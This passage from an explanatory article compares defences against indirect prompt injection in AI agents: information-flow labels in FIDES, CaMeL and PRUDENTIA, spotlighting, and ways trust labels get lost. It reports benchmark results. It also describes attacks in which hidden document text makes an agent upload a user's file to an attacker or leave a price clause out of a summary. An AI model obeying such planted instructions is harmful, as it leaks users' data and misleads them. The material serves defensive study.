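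The label has to describe who wrote the content, which may not be the person who uploaded it. A buyer uploads the supplier's contract from an employee account, so an application that labelled files by account would give the contract the lighter scan meant for internal files. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest attaching a tag such as "from_user_upload" to every value extracted from a user's file. A lighter scan for internal files also gives an attacker a reason to break into an employee's account and send the contract from there.

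### Limiting actions with information-flow control

Information-flow control is an established security technique that tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents in FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft.

FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything made from several pieces takes the lowest trust level among them. For example, if a buyer asks an agent to summarise a supplier's contract, the request is trusted but the contract is untrusted, so the summary is untrusted. Before the agent uses a tool, software outside the model checks the labels and allows consequential actions, such as payments, only if their inputs are trusted. The check doesn't depend on the contract's wording, so an attacker can't get past it by rephrasing an instruction hidden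 in the contract.

A second label records who may read the data. Suppose the buyer and the finance director may read the budget, while the buyer and the supplier may read the contract. Only the buyer may read text based on both documents, so the agent can't send it to the supplier. This rule also prevents accidental leaks when nobody has planted an instruction.

A simple agent would be of little use under the first rule, because after it opened the contract, everything it did would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids much of this problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. If the buyer asks for a summary of the contract to go to a manager, it works like this:

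1. The planning model asks for the contract. FIDES stores the text and gives the model only a name for it, called a variable.
2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents of that variable.
3. FIDES stores the summary in another variable and labels it untrusted.
4. The planning model sends the second variable to the manager.

The manager's address and the decision to send the message both come from the buyer's request, so the action is trusted even though the message isn't. The white sentence reaches the second model, called the quarantined model, but never the planning model.

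In other tasks, the next action depends on the document's content. FIDES can then limit the quarantined model to a restricted answer, such as yes or no. If the question is whether the contract allows annual price increases, the planning model can use the answer to decide whether to involve the legal department. An attacker may be able to make the answer wrong but can't use it to pass on a new command.

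### Test results for FIDES and CaMeL

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either.

The zero needs some qualification. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues labelled a type of field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A developer has to assign labels without knowing where attacks will come from. Costa and colleagues also didn't count attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its actions or leaking confidential data, so an attack that made the agent leave a clause out of a contract summary wouldn't count.

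Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model turns the user's request into a short program before either it or a quarantined model reads the document. The quarantined model extracts information when the program needs it. An interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks those tags before every tool call.

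The separation makes CaMeL less flexible. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES lets the planning model choose to read the untrusted text, but restricts its later actions if it does.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL on AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw, a rival system from the same paper, completed 59. The testers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it, which may have lowered its score. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL a completion rate of 67%, but the source they cite is an unrelated paper. The evidence that CaMeL blocks attacks is therefore clearer than the evidence on how much its defences reduce its usefulness.

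Newer systems try to reduce that drawback. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES and gave the planning model the labels and rules, so it could avoid actions that FIDES would block. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks CaMeL's whole plan before any tool runs. If a company requires approval before every payment, CaMeLoT can reject a plan without that step and prompt the model to repair it.

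Developers can also try FIDES. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced its release in May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents.

### Marking untrusted text inside the prompt

A simpler way to use the label is to tell the model about it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes several versions of this method. With delimiting, the developer puts a marker before and after the document and tells the model not to obey anything in between. Datamarking repeats a marker throughout the document, so that even a short passage is marked as coming from outside.

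*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of this labelling that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. Google's tests suggested that this worked mainly by changing how the model divided the attacker's words into tokens. The model became less likely to act on the planted instruction but could still summarise most of the text well. Google expects the method to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

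Spotlighting depends on the model following its instructions. If the model follows the white sentence despite the markers, nothing else prevents the action. With FIDES, the policy check will still block a payment based on the contract even if the model is completely fooled.

Spotlighting can help where FIDES can't, however, because it is meant to stop the model from obeying the instruction at all. It may therefore prevent a false summary as well as a harmful action. It also adds little enough overhead to use alongside information-flow control. The application should add the markers after the scan, because they could break up the phrases that the scanner looks for.

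### How labels get lost

A plain string has no field for its source. If the extractor returns only the contract's text, the application has to store the label separately and reattach it before the model reads the text. A safer interface would return the text and label in one record.

The label can also disappear later. Many applications divide documents into chunks and store them in a search index. If the application saves the label only with the original file, an assistant that retrieves the price clause months later will have no sign that a supplier wrote it. A summary can lose its label when an employee saves it among the company's own documents. Losing the label is riskier still in an assistant's memory. If text in the contract causes the assistant to save a note that this supplier's invoices need no approval, a later session may treat the note as the user's own preference.

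The remedy is to copy the label onto everything made from the document. According to Microsoft's documentation, Agent Framework does this by default for tools that transform text, so a summary of untrusted text is also labelled untrusted. But a developer can override this default by declaring a tool's output trusted.

Unlabelled content needs a safe default, but Microsoft's pages give conflicting accounts of what Agent Framework does. The May announcement warns that the framework treats the output of a tool the developer forgot to label as trusted. The documentation says such output is untrusted by default, but that an individual piece of content without a label is treated as trusted. A developer should test the installed version with an unlabelled document before relying on either description.

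Labels also have to stay attached to data when it moves from one program to another. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experiment that sends them through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools. The labels travel in an optional metadata field, so a program that doesn't support them can still use the tool but will ignore the labels.

A program can also replace a correct label with a wrong one. With the experimental feature switched on, GitHub's server labels files from public repositories as untrusted and files from private ones as trusted. This is a reasonable shortcut for a company's own code, but if an employee saves the supplier's contract in a private repository, the server labels the unchanged contract as trusted.

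Windows has had a similar problem with the Mark of the Web, a label that browsers and email programs attach to files from the internet. Windows warns users before they run a marked program, and Microsoft Office opens marked documents in a restricted mode. Windows stores the mark beside the file's contents, so a copy loses the mark if it is saved to a USB stick whose format doesn't support such extra data.

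7-Zip, a free archive program, also lost the mark during extraction. Before version 24.09, released in November 2024, an attacker could put one archive inside another so that the outer archive had the mark but the extracted files did not (CVE-2025-0411). Windows therefore did not warn about those files. Trend Micro, a security company, reported that attackers had used the flaw against Ukrainian organisations before the fix. A document extractor creates the same problem if it returns a bare string without the upload's untrusted label.

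### Can a clean scan raise trust?

The case for raising trust after a clean scan is that most uploads are harmless. If 1% of documents carry an injection, a permanent untrusted label restricts 99 harmless ones for every malicious one. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel an untrusted document as trusted after a prompt-injection classifier passes it. They say this could make agents more useful but warn against weakening the security guarantee too much.

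Parsewall takes the opposite position and never treats a document as trusted, even when the scan finds nothing. The main argument for this is that a trusted label removes the protection that would still work if the classifier was wrong, so an attacker would only have to fool the classifier.

The value of a clean verdict depends heavily on the scanner. Suppose again that 1% of uploads carry an injection. A clean verdict from PromptGuard would lower the probability of an injection only to about 0.8%, given its recall in CrackedPDFs. The benchmark's best realistic detector would lower it to about one in 48,000, but only if real attacks resembled those in the test. Neither figure applies to an instruction in the supplier's logo if the extractor never returned it.

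A clean scan is therefore a good reason to let the model read the contract, but not to let the contract control a payment. The company could relax the rules for less harmful actions without changing the label. Tallam and Miller propose three tiers: a basic check for reading open data, a quick confirmation for changes within the user's own environment, and full checks with stronger approval for irreversible or external actions. The idea is sensible, but their evidence comes from other access-control systems, not from tests with CaMeL.

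A user can also change the label. PRUDENTIA can prompt the user to endorse untrusted data, which it then treats as trusted. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email lists ten tasks, and the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

Endorsing a document with hidden text is risky because the buyer may endorse the white sentence without knowing it is there. The application should show the buyer the exact text that the model will receive, not just the rendered page. Few buyers would read that text carefully for a long contract, so endorsing a single clause would be safer than endorsing the whole document.

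### A stolen file and a false summary

An attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for working with a user's files, shows where the label could help. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports a demonstration by PromptArmor, a security firm that shares its name with the detector in the résumé study. The researchers hid an instruction in a Word document in white, one-point type. The document looked like a skill, a set of instructions for Claude on how to do a type of task.

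When the user asked Cowork to analyse files with the skill, Claude followed instructions in the hidden text and uploaded the largest available file to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the address belonged to Anthropic, and no step needed human approval. The researchers first tested the attack on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model, but a version of it also worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

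FIDES's policy check would have blocked the upload or asked the user, because Claude chose the upload after reading an untrusted document. CaMeL could also have detected that the access key for the upload came from the document. Both checks depend on where the action came from, which the sandbox's list of approved addresses didn't take into account. A rule about who may read the data could have stopped the theft too, but only if it checked which account would receive the file. A rule that only checked that the data was going to Anthropic would have allowed the upload, as the sandbox did.

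Using the label on a skill would be harder than it sounds, because users install a skill so that Claude will follow its instructions. If Cowork refused every action based on an untrusted skill, most skills from the internet would be useless, but if the user endorsed the skill, the hidden instruction would become trusted too. It would be better to let untrusted skills control harmless steps, such as formatting a report, and require approval for anything that sends data outside the computer.

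The false summary is harder to prevent. Suppose the white sentence makes the assistant leave the price-increase clause out of its summary. FIDES wouldn't block the summary, because it doesn't treat a reply to the user as a consequential action. Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with an email that tells the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. A stricter policy could require trusted content in every outgoing message, but then the agent couldn't send even an accurate summary of the contract.

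Microsoft's announcement advises against using FIDES in agents without privileged tools, where the worst result is "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". That is reasonable advice on where to install FIDES, but a wrong answer can still be expensive. The buyer may sign the contract because the summary didn't mention the annual increase, or because the extracted text contained a false price.

The label can still help if it stays attached to the summary. The application could tell the buyer that the summary relies on text from the supplier and link each term to the printed page. It could also stop another program from automatically approving the contract based on the summary. Neither measure would restore the missing clause. Someone who doesn't know it exists won't look for it unless the company's review includes a standard question about price increases.

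### The cost in lost usefulness

Policy checks made it harder for agents to complete honest tasks. The table shows Costa and colleagues' completion rates with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
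| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of this loss occurred because GPT-4o often confused the variables or failed to use the quarantined model properly. In the travel environment, the stronger o1 model raised FIDES's completion rate from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably lose less from such errors.

A better model can't eliminate the remaining loss in usefulness, because some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted content. In about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right sequence of actions depended on the data the agent found. Many banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocked most of the actions that followed, as its rules required, even though the files were harmless.

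Paying a supplier's invoice involves the same conflict. The amount and the account number both come from a document that anyone could have written, so a strict policy would block the payment. A company could partly avoid the conflict by taking the account number from its own supplier records and having a person approve the amount on the invoice. This would also have stopped the phishing attack described earlier, in which hidden text changed a vendor's payment details.

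Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like the one in the table exaggerate the loss in usefulness. The ordinary agent in the first column can take any action without asking, whereas many real agents need a person's approval before each consequential action. On successful AgentDojo tasks with o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals and FIDES needed about 19. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks, less than half of FIDES's rate. Fewer requests may also improve security, because people who see too many tend to approve them without reading.

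The argument is convincing for companies that already require approval, but weaker for companies whose agents act without it, since those companies would mainly notice the new interruptions. The count also assumes that a person would approve every necessary action and that the policies are correct.

Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model also makes an agent more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extended CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In the basic version of that system, the planning model accounted for most of the cost because it had to write long plans covering many possible situations.

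Labelling has another drawback in long sessions. When Agent Framework's main model reads untrusted text directly, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that text. A buyer who opens the supplier's contract in the morning could find that the assistant won't update an unrelated order in the afternoon. Starting a separate session for each contract would avoid this, as long as the assistant didn't carry unlabelled notes from one session to the next.
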